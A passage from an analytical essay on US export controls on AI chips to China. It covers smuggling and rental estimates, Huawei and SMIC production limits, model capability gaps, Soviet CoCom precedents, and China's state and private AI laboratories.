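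The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that, according to the firm's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. That is above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and SemiAnalysis published its figure seven months later.

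In *Covert Compute*, a report from the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace how the chips travel. Some went to Chinese universities and some through South-East Asia. Kondi also examined the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under American scrutiny. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented chips to the Chinese technology group Alibaba and others, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers. American officials suspect Megaspeed of smuggling.

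The Megaspeed case shows how much the controls depended on a company's registered address. The bureau extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide in October 2023. Three weeks later, McGuire writes, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity, and four days after that it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It then had no customers and almost no money. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but it kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers.

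The controls also leave a gap for sales inside the United States. A Chinese-owned company can legally buy chips there and needs a licence only to export them. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two such buyers.

Rented chips are harder to count than smuggled ones because they never enter China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and Chinese production, plus the 660,000 smuggled. If the two estimates describe roughly the same date, Chinese companies would have to be renting 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents for both to be right.

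*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available for anyone to rent. It starts with the roughly 20 million supplied by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips from 2022 to 2025. It removes sales to China and to companies without cloud businesses, which leaves 16 million, and then deducts what the leading American AI developers use. On that basis, Chinese customers would need only a few per cent of the market to reach 500,000.

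### What China makes for itself

Most Chinese accelerators come from Huawei, which relies on SMIC to manufacture its Ascend processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these estimates conservative and assumed that Ascend would need no more than 20,000 wafers a month.

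The number of working processors also depends on yield. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of Huawei's AI processors at nearly 40 per cent, up from about 20 per cent a year earlier. A wafer holds about 80 of these processors. At a yield of 40 per cent, 20,000 wafers a month would give about 640,000 working processors monthly, or 7.7 million a year. A yield of 20 per cent would give half as many. Huawei's better accelerators use two processors each.

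A processor needs memory to work as an accelerator, and according to Epoch AI, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei for now. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even after using stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI are describing different stages of production, so there can be a surplus of processors and a severe shortage of finished accelerators at the same time.

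Chinese memory makers are expanding, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 and the weaker performance of Huawei's chips to then become the main limit. It forecasts that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030, because Nvidia is improving its designs too and can use denser manufacturing processes that Huawei cannot.

Those processes depend on lithography. According to press reports from December 2025, Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that could generate the light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A production machine also needs extremely accurate mirrors and must run reliably for thousands of wafers. Until China has one, SMIC depends on the immersion machines that the MATCH Act would stop ASML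 from selling.

### China's share of the world's compute

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies can use a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents of compute, by adding up chip shipments, smuggling reports, Chinese production and rented Western capacity. The next day it published a second estimate of 2.8 million, based on how much compute China's AI services would need. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the second estimate's author already knew the first result and described the method as partly guesswork.

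By Epoch AI's figures, the chips inside China at the end of 2025 amounted to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or about a tenth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of American-designed chips sold worldwide since 2022. ChinaTalk's count, which includes rented chips, would raise the share to about an eighth.

Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which builds Google's accelerators, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. By these estimates, that is about as much compute as China had at the end of 2025.

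### The distance between the best models

Chinese AI models are much closer to the American frontier than Chinese chips are. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch measures the lag by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. In January 2026 it calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

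In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on nearly all of them. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

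The difference in test scores can grow while the lag in months holds steady. Neither measure includes models that developers on either side have not released.

The gap in models can be shorter than the gap in chips because Chinese developers can train on imported, smuggled or rented chips instead of Chinese-made ones. They can also learn from published research and from the output of American models. Training one good model takes far less hardware than serving hundreds of millions of users, so a shortage of compute may first limit how widely Chinese companies can offer their models.

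### What the controls did to companies

Economists have found it easier to measure the controls' effect on American suppliers than on Chinese industry. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), studied American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. The usual design for such a question is a difference-in-differences comparison:

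effect = (change in affected companies) − (change in similar unaffected companies)

The second term removes the effect of anything that happened to both groups, such as a recession. After the controls, affected American suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not target. They did not replace them with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Their share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to what overall market movements would have predicted, a total loss of $130 billion in market value. Their bank borrowing, profits and employment also fell.

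These results cover many kinds of technology besides AI chips. Nvidia's experience since 2022 has been very different, because demand from the rest of the world grew so fast that the company could sell nearly every chip it could get made. A company with fewer alternative buyers, such as a maker of chip-making machines, is probably closer to the study's average.

The same method is much harder to apply to Chinese companies. The chip rules hit China's whole AI industry at once, leaving few similar but unaffected companies for comparison. Beijing also raised its support for chip makers during the same years, including a new state investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024. A rise in Chinese chip output or patents after 2022 could reflect that money, a response to the controls, or both. Patents are an especially unreliable measure because Chinese authorities have often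 rewarded companies for filing them.

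## What the Soviet record implies for AI chip controls

Supporters and critics of the chip controls both look to the Soviet Union for evidence because Chinese industry offers few clean comparisons. The supporters' argument has four steps.

1. Western governments denied technology to the Soviet Union, and this slowed its progress.
2. AI depends on compute, and the United States and its allies hold the chokepoints in producing it.
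3. Denial can therefore slow China's progress in AI now.
4. Slower Chinese progress makes the United States and its allies safer.

The critics have an argument of their own.

1. The Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it was bad at absorbing technology, not because it could not get any.
2. China is good at absorbing technology.
3. Denial will therefore do less to China than supporters hope, and it may push China to replace its foreign suppliers sooner.

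### The Soviet precedent

Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", while Lind and Mastanduno conclude in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that the Soviet Union was "thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". These claims can both be true. Levin and colleagues, writing for Stanford's Hoover History Lab, lean towards the second and note that even studies designed to find an effect of the controls found little evidence of one. Merton cites the economist Morris Bornstein, who concluded in 1985 that Western technology had raised Soviet productivity only modestly because industry struggled to absorb it.

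The evidence varies by product, however. Looser controls in the 1970s did not shorten the Soviet lag in mainframes. Chip-making equipment is a better precedent for denying exports, because the Soviet Union smuggled it on a large scale and had few other good sources. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the CIA reported in 1982 that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. If leaks sped up Soviet work on chips, a tighter embargo would have slowed it.

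The Soviet case therefore supports controls on ASML's machines more strongly than controls on finished accelerators. It is also weak evidence about accelerator controls, because many Soviet offices left good computers idle, while a company like DeepSeek could use almost any number of chips.

### Why a good absorber can lose more

The critics' argument has a gap between its second and third steps. Levin and colleagues write that if Soviet scientists could not take advantage of American technology, tighter controls would have made only a marginal difference. By the same reasoning, controls should hurt a country more if its engineers *can* take advantage of the technology. The cost of denial is a difference between two outcomes:

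cost of denial = what the buyer would achieve with the technology − what it achieves without it

The Yerevan memory factory made so little with its Japanese equipment that a refusal to sell it would have reduced Soviet output very little. A competent manufacturer without a good substitute would have lost nearly all the output it got from the equipment. But competent manufacturers are also better at finding or building substitutes, so the effect of denial depends on how hard the item is to replace.

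EUV lithography is very hard to replace. Chris Miller argues in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if Washington had not pressed the Dutch government to block the sale. He thinks SMIC would then have bought many more with public money and become the largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. That may be too generous to SMIC, because Samsung and Intel both own EUV machines and neither has come close to TSMC in making AI chips. But SMIC was clearly a capable buyer. The Canadian analysis firm TechInsights, cited in War on the Rocks, found that SMIC had been making 7-nanometre chips since 2021 and had moved there from 14 nanometres in two years.

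That finding also counts against how Washington designed the rules. The October 2022 controls were meant to hold China at 14 nanometres, a level SMIC had already passed.

Accelerators are easier to replace because a developer can use a larger number of weaker chips. Lind and Mastanduno quote an expert who thought a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That ratio is probably too high, because the H800 differed from the H100 mainly in its connections to other chips. Even at that ratio, a company that can afford the extra chips and electricity can train its model.

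Miller's assessment of six years of restrictions follows the same pattern. He finds that the limits on chip-making tools severely slowed Chinese chip production. As late as 2024, Huawei's largest supplier was a shell company, rather than a Chinese factory, that obtained more than two million chips from TSMC. The limits on finished chips did not seriously slow the improvement of Chinese models. They may have made it harder to offer those models to large numbers of users, and DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1 in 2025. Miller also finds that the controls kept Chinese companies from supplying AI data centres abroad. The Malaysian government retracted the one foreign deal he could identify, for 3,000 Huawei processors.

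Lind and Mastanduno suggest instead that scarcity forced Chinese developers to write more efficient software, so the controls may have sped up Chinese innovation. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the ban on advanced chips as the problem in 2024, saying "Money has never been the problem for us". DeepSeek also published many of its methods, so American developers could apply the same savings to far more chips. Scarcity can explain why a Chinese company found an efficient method first, but that company is no better off than it would have been with the method and more chips.

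### How well China absorbs technology

Lind and Mastanduno make a good case that Chinese companies absorb technology far better than Soviet ones did. For decades China required foreign investors to share technology, and its companies learned from it while competing with foreign rivals. China now supplies about 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and about 80 per cent of its lithium-ion batteries. The Soviet Union had no comparable success in any civilian technology.

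The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that these successes are typical. Ding (2023) told a US congressional commission that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. He developed the argument in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) and summarised it in *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024).

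Ding's example is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. By 1970 it led the world in research spending as a share of national output, and American officials worried that it was training about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. A comparison of countries across nine areas of technology ranked it first at introducing innovations and last at adopting them throughout the economy. Observers who counted inventions and scientists therefore overrated it.

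Ding finds a similar imbalance in China. The country ranked 83rd, 67 places below the United States, on an international index of access to and use of information technology. Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt industrial software and smart sensors. To estimate how many universities could train ordinary AI engineers, Ding set a low bar and counted those with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21 China had 29 and the United States had 159.

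These figures have weaknesses. The index also measures access to technology across the population, so it may reflect rural poverty as much as business habits. The count of universities is old for a fast-moving field. The host of Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* also suggested to Ding that China's powerful technology companies and its enthusiasm for open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, may now be closing the gap.

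Levin and colleagues think China absorbs foreign technology better than the Soviet Union did but shares some of its faults. In 1996 only 27 per cent of Chinese research and development took place in the private sector, against about 80 per cent in the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Private companies have since taken on a much larger role. From 1991 to 2002, 95 per cent of China's spending on imported technology went on hardware and very little on licences, so buyers got products without much of the know-how behind them. The Bucy task force had warned that the know-how was more valuable than the products.

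Levin and colleagues conclude that a country's innovation depends more on how it organises research and manages talent than on the trade restrictions it faces. Critics of chip controls can cite this, but Levin and colleagues criticise broad restrictions and consider controls on a short list of sensitive military technologies necessary.

Ding and his critics are partly describing different things. A country's leading companies can absorb technology well even if most of its businesses do not. The Soviet Union, for example, built good missiles while its offices struggled with mainframes. China's ability to replace foreign chips depends on a few companies, such as SMIC, Huawei and the memory makers, which have absorbed a great deal of technology. Ding's evidence applies to the millions of ordinary businesses that will determine whether AI makes China much richer.

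Even in compute, China has some of the problems the Soviet Union had. Miller cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of its AI chips may be unused, many of them in badly run data centres belonging to state-owned companies. Galeev and Sastry compare the Chinese companies and local governments that stockpile chips to the Soviet ministries that bid against one another for the same IBM machines. They add that Beijing is trying to coordinate the provinces through its "unified national market" policy.

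The 80 per cent figure is an upper limit, and idle chips are often older or scattered over many small sites, which makes them hard to use for training. But if half of the 1.9 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count were idle, using them would add about 950,000, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggled compute.

### Whether denial speeds up substitution

China planned to replace foreign suppliers before the recent chip controls began. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a Chinese roadmap of September 2015 that set a goal of largely replacing imports in key industries by 2025. The first of the recent controls, on the telecommunications company ZTE, came in April 2018.

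But the controls may have given companies a reason to take part. A Chinese phone maker that could buy the best foreign chips had little reason to help a weaker domestic supplier, even if the roadmap called for it. Once foreign supply became uncertain, the domestic supplier was a form of insurance. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* accepts that the controls strengthened China's effort, but finds that the equipment restrictions limited Chinese production beyond 7 nanometres in the near term. It notes that Chinese output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8 per cent in 2022. The main controls came only in October of that year, so most of the fall must have had other causes.

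The best measurement of how export controls affect companies comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of certain civilian products with military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the restricted products with similar ones that narrowly escaped the list. Affected Chinese companies sharply cut their imports of the restricted products. Their research spending rose by 49.1 per cent, their patenting by 41.3 per cent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 per cent. Patenting rose in both related and unrelated technologies.

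Patents are a doubtful measure of innovation in China, but research spending and the number of inventors also rose, so the result is hard to dismiss as paperwork. It shows that losing access to products led companies to put more effort into research, but not that they learned to make those products themselves. Few of the products can have been as hard to make as an EUV machine.

Earlier embargoes also encouraged countries to develop substitutes, with mixed results. The Soviet pipe industry grew after the steel-pipe embargo of 1962, while France's Plan Calcul failed to produce a strong computer maker. China's engineers have an EUV prototype but are probably at least two years from making chips with it. Critics are therefore right that controls encourage substitution, but the controls still do what their supporters want until a substitute works.

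### Where China differs from the Soviet Union

*From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the United States and China are far more evenly matched than the United States and the Soviet Union were. Several differences from the Cold War make denying technology to a rival harder now, and two make it easier.

| Feature | Soviet Union | China | Effect on controls |
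|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with the countries imposing controls | At most a tenth of their trade, for the whole Soviet bloc | Largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Harder |
| Technology exports | Little outside the bloc | Worldwide, though hardly any AI chips | Harder |
| Engineers with foreign experience | Very few | Many, including former staff of ASML and TSMC | Harder |
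| Means of retaliation | Little in high technology | Gallium, germanium, graphite, antimony and rare earths | Harder |
| Difficulty of copying the key product | IBM published manuals for its mainframes | Nobody outside ASML has built a production EUV machine | Easier |
| Number of suppliers | Several countries, some outside CoCom | One for EUV, three for most high-bandwidth memory | Easier |

The Soviet Union also made CoCom's work easier by avoiding trade. The Jamestown Foundation (2023), an American research institute, notes that Stalin kept his country and its allies out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, and describes the bloc's isolation as itself an export barrier. China, by contrast, put similar effort into joining world trade.

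Foreign engineers may matter more than any shipment of goods. Soviet computing had few foreign specialists like the two American defectors who promoted Zelenograd, whereas China has recruited many from foreign chip companies. Huawei has hired many former employees of ASML and of the American toolmakers Applied Materials and Lam Research for a centre that develops lithography machines. They bring the practical experience that Ryad's programmers lacked. Export controls cannot undo the transfer of knowledge once an engineer has moved, although American rules do restrict what American citizens may do for Chinese chip plants.

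Copying a mainframe was easy compared with copying an EUV machine. A team could read IBM's manuals and run IBM's programs on its own machine to check whether it had succeeded. An EUV machine weighs about 165 tonnes and costs over $100 million. Its mirrors and light sources took Western suppliers decades to perfect, and no manual describes how to make them.

### Lists, leaks and allies

Lind and Mastanduno warn from CoCom's experience that control lists grow, goods leak and allies quarrel. They argue that lists grow because most advanced technology has some military use, presidents use controls to punish or reward other governments, and politicians do not want to look soft. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American politicians were outraged to learn that Soviet units were using trucks from a plant with Western equipment. Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan,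 promised a "small yard" of controlled technology behind a "high fence". A former official of that administration told Lind and Mastanduno that keeping the yard small was a daily struggle.

CoCom's own list had roughly halved by the mid-1970s, though, and pressure to widen the controls rose again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Lind and Mastanduno themselves write that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo. Washington has also both widened and loosened the AI controls. It added memory and rented chips, but it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and let Nvidia sell the H200 to China.

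Reversing export controls also does damage. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted chip-design software and the H20 chip, then relaxed both restrictions by August, reportedly in exchange for easier access to Chinese minerals. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a Texas National Security Review interview about the article, Mastanduno describes allies objecting that Washington could not ask them for restrictions and then make a side deal. Carter had annoyed companies for similar reasons when he refused and later approved the sale of a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency.

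How easily controlled goods leak depends heavily on their size. Several accelerators fit in a shoebox, and a buyer can resell them many times. An EUV machine is too large to hide in luggage, and ASML would know if one went missing. Controls on older machines are weaker because ASML sold many of them to China legally. Chinese companies stockpiled them after Washington announced its controls but before the Dutch and Japanese governments matched them. CoCom avoided this gap because its members decided together, so its rules took effect everywhere at once.

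Galeev and Sastry think CoCom's central failure on chips was that nobody could track a controlled product after it left the factory. Buyers signed false declarations and passed goods on through third countries. They support a proposal by Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird for a registry of exported AI chips, so that the Bureau of Industry and Security would know who holds each one. A registry could have exposed a case like Megaspeed's sooner. It would not show who was using the chips remotely, so rented computing would need separate checks.

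Quarrels with allies could do the most damage to chip controls. In the early 1980s the United States extended its sanctions over Poland to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to fulfil their contracts anyway. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Foreign companies can also respond to controls by removing American parts from their products. After Washington tightened its rules on satellites, American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005.

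Washington has more leverage over chips than it had over pipelines, because almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools or software. A former Biden official said the Dutch government agreed to limit sales to China only "under significant duress". But allies also have more to lose, because South Korea's memory makers and the Dutch company ASML earn a lot from China. Beijing has also told South Korea that it may cut off rare-earth minerals if Korean products containing them go to American military contractors.

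Scholars disagree about whether a new CoCom would help. Galeev and Sastry want stronger multilateral institutions, and Levin and colleagues want a short control list that several countries update together. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a formal body because it would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between their main ally and their largest trading partner. The small number of suppliers supports Lind and Mastanduno's position. To deny China EUV machines, Washington needs the cooperation of only one company and one government. It would need a broad agreement only for a broad list, which Lind and Mastanduno also advise against. They think the controls are worth keeping if the list stays short.

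### Whether compute is still the right lever

The supporters' argument also assumes that AI progress depends on compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives evidence on both sides. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI developer Anthropic, wrote on 4 December 2026 that the growth in model capabilities in recent years had come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same number of operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

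China can easily manage a training run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a run achieves a third of that speed, as is common on large clusters, it needs about 3.5 million chip-days, or 35,000 H100s for 100 days. That is less than 2 per cent of the compute in China by Epoch AI's count. No realistic export control could prevent such a run, which helps to explain why Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones.

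Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments use compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

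A developer with as much research labour as its rival but a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35 per cent of the rival's rate (0.1 to the power of 0.45). To match the rival, it would need about 6.6 times as much research labour. Hiring people might once have closed part of that gap, but AI systems now do a growing share of research, and they run on chips, so a shortage of compute also reduces research labour.

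Tadepalli used the model to reassess a finding by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. When Tadepalli accounts for the extra compute the company would have had reason to buy, the share falls below half. Tadepalli concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. The model's exponents are a modelling choice, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on them.

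The model leaves out an important shortcut for followers, which is that a Chinese developer does not have to rediscover what American developers have already found. If the model were complete, a Chinese developer with a tenth of the research compute would fall further behind every year, but Epoch AI did not find the gap steadily widening. American developers now publish less about their methods, which would make the shortage of compute a greater handicap.

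Some methods also help a company more when it has more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The method might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. A follower that copies such a method but trains at a smaller scale gains less from it.

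Compute controls therefore still affect Chinese AI, but more slowly and less directly than US officials assumed when they wrote the 2022 rules. They cannot stop China from training a strong model, but they can reduce how many experiments its developers run and how many users they serve.

### What a lead of months can buy

Lind and Mastanduno's most uncomfortable point for supporters of chip controls is that the Soviet Union threatened NATO for four decades even though its computers were years behind. Its weapons designers found ways to work around poor chips. The four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb did not stop the Soviet bomb programme either.

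A lag protects other countries only from some dangers. If a weapon or model is dangerous once it reaches a certain level, a seven-month lag only delays the danger by seven months. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would still be dangerous even if a better one existed elsewhere. The lag matters more in a direct contest, where a defender with a stronger model might find and repair weaknesses in important software before an attacker's model could find them, provided that the software's owners installed the repairs in time.

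The gap between the best American and Chinese models averages seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. That is too short for a country to gain most of the economic and military benefits of a new technology, because armed forces take years to buy and learn to use new equipment, and businesses take years to reorganise their work. Ding's argument implies that the country whose companies adopt AI fastest will gain more than the one that has the best model for half a year.

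The American lead over China might be long enough to allow reasonable precautions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes it is, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten chip controls. The essay, published in November 2026, proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. A seven-month lead would cover two or three such waits, and a four-month lead only one or two. Each wait shortens the lead unless American developers can regain the time.

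A company considering a wait also has to think about its lead over its closest competitors, which are other American companies and may be only weeks behind. Kaplan's article was a reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that developers adopt common limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unless the companies hold back together, a longer lead over China won't result in extra testing. Lind makes the same point about governments in the interview, saying that slowing a rival is useful only if the United States uses the extra time.

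The value of the time gained through chip controls depends on when AI transforms the economy. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* considers whether this is two or three years away or more than a decade. China will probably lack a working EUV machine and enough good memory for most of the next three years, so an early breakthrough would come while the controls are at their strongest. Over a decade, Chinese factories would have time to replace much of what they cannot buy, and the controls would have given them a reason to do so faster.

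## What the Soviet record implies for state-led AI programmes

A government that wants to lead in AI can also try to direct the work at home. Critics of such programmes often cite Soviet computing, while supporters cite the Soviet bomb and rockets. The better precedent depends on how the government uses its money and authority.

### Four roles for the state

A state can buy technology from companies that compete for its orders, as the American armed services and atomic laboratories bought computers in the 1950s. It can subsidise several rival companies, as Japan did with its computer makers in the 1960s. It can pick one company as a national champion, as Britain did with ICL and France with CII. Or it can develop the technology in its own laboratories.

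| State's role | Who chooses the design | After a failure | Past example | Present example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Competing companies | The state buys elsewhere | American computers, 1950s | Chinese police contracts for facial recognition |
| Subsidiser of rivals | Competing companies | Weak companies can close | Japanese computers, 1960s | Chinese government investment funds |
| Picker of champions | One favoured company | The state usually rescues or merges it | ICL and CII | Russia's Sber, Saudi Arabia's Humain |
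| Owner of the laboratory | Officials and institute directors | The institute gets new orders | Soviet computing | Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory |

Soviet computing was an extreme case of state ownership. The state owned the institutes, the factories that built their designs, the suppliers of parts and nearly all the customers. A public laboratory in a market economy can buy its chips from Nvidia, hire people from companies and compare its work with theirs. So the Soviet record is strong evidence against state control of a whole industry, but much weaker evidence against a public laboratory that works alongside private companies.

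### China's state laboratories

China does all four things at once, so it is the best place to compare them. In 2017 its government published a national AI plan and began naming leading companies to a "national team", each responsible for one branch of the technology. It also backed new research institutes, including the Beijing Academy of AI, which opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the city. The governments of Guangdong and Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory the same year, according to *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a policy brief from MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

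In 2021 the Beijing academy announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. But Wu Dao used only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so it was less powerful than the count suggested, and it never became a widely used product. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Chinese commentators asked why the state's plan of five years earlier had not produced such a breakthrough. Many Chinese laboratories then built on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had published.

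Peng Cheng Laboratory has focused on shared infrastructure. It helped Huawei train its PanGu language models on Ascend processors, and it leads a project to link computing centres across China into one network. Its director, Gao Wen, expects customers to buy computing power as they buy electricity, without caring where it comes from. The plan resembles Glushkov's proposed network of computer centres and faces some of the same obstacles. By March 2023 more than thirty cities were building or planning their own AI computing centres, and the head of the national data agency warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction. MERICS saw a risk that bureaucratic rivalry would fragment the investment.

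The planned computing power is also modest. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives the network's target as 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) by 2025 and calculates that the five main American AI developers already had about thirty times as much at the end of 2024. That calculation assumes each H100 performs 4,000 trillion operations a second, twice the usual figure for 8-bit numbers, so about fifteen times is more realistic. Even the lower ratio assumes that the Chinese target is measured in the same kind of operation.

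### What the Shanghai laboratory built

Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to testing whether a Chinese state institute can make a leading general model. *Intern-S1* (2025), by the laboratory's Intern-S1 Team, describes a model for scientific work that also handles ordinary text and images. For the language part, the team took Qwen3-235B, which the private company Alibaba had published, and trained it further on 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than half of them scientific.

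The next version has four times as many experts, the model's specialised parts, and a trillion parameters in total. In *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), the laboratory compared it with models including Kimi-K2.5, from the private Chinese company Moonshot, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Selected scores are below.

| Test | Subject | Intern-S1-Pro | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner | Scientific reasoning | 55.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
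| MatBench | Properties of materials | 72.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 86.6 | 87.1 | 85.9 |
| IMO-Answer-Bench | Olympiad mathematics | 77.3 | 81.8 | 86.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 74.3 | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| GAIA | Research tasks using web search | 77.4 | 79.9 | 71.1 |

The state laboratory's model beat Kimi-K2.5 on eight of nine scientific tests but trailed it on all six general tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and web research. It did better on several other tests, such as finding objects in pictures and following detailed instructions.

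Some of the model's scientific lead comes from specialised training. It scored 52.5 on one set of biology tasks, against 10.7 for Kimi-K2.5, but the team had trained it on the same data as a model made for those tasks. Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 probably had no such training. Training a model for this work is a sensible use of public money, because few customers would pay a private company to predict the stability of proteins. But it is not the same as reaching the frontier in general ability, and the laboratory started from a private company's model.

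State institutes have also trained people for private companies. Tang Jie, who led the Wu Dao project, helped found the AI company Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao before founding Moonshot. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, an engineer at Lebedev's institute who thought a project was going badly could not leave to start a rival.

### What public support the private laboratories had

The Chinese models closest to the American frontier have come from private laboratories such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 records of AI services that developers had filed with Chinese regulators by November 2025, and found that private companies had dominated the development and deployment of models since 2023. State bodies mostly built infrastructure and narrow applications, such as a model for civil engineers from Tongji University. The records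 list each family of models once, however often its developer updates it, and leave out military and internal systems. They therefore show who was active but are weak evidence of whose models were best.

DeepSeek came close to the AI frontier with private money and no outside investors, and the state invested only later. A hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its early work, including the R1 model of January 2025. The company first raised outside money in June 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Liang put in a controlling share himself, and the largest other backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, describes the arrangement as a way for Liang to keep control. In October the company raised nearly $16 billion more,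 this time with some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

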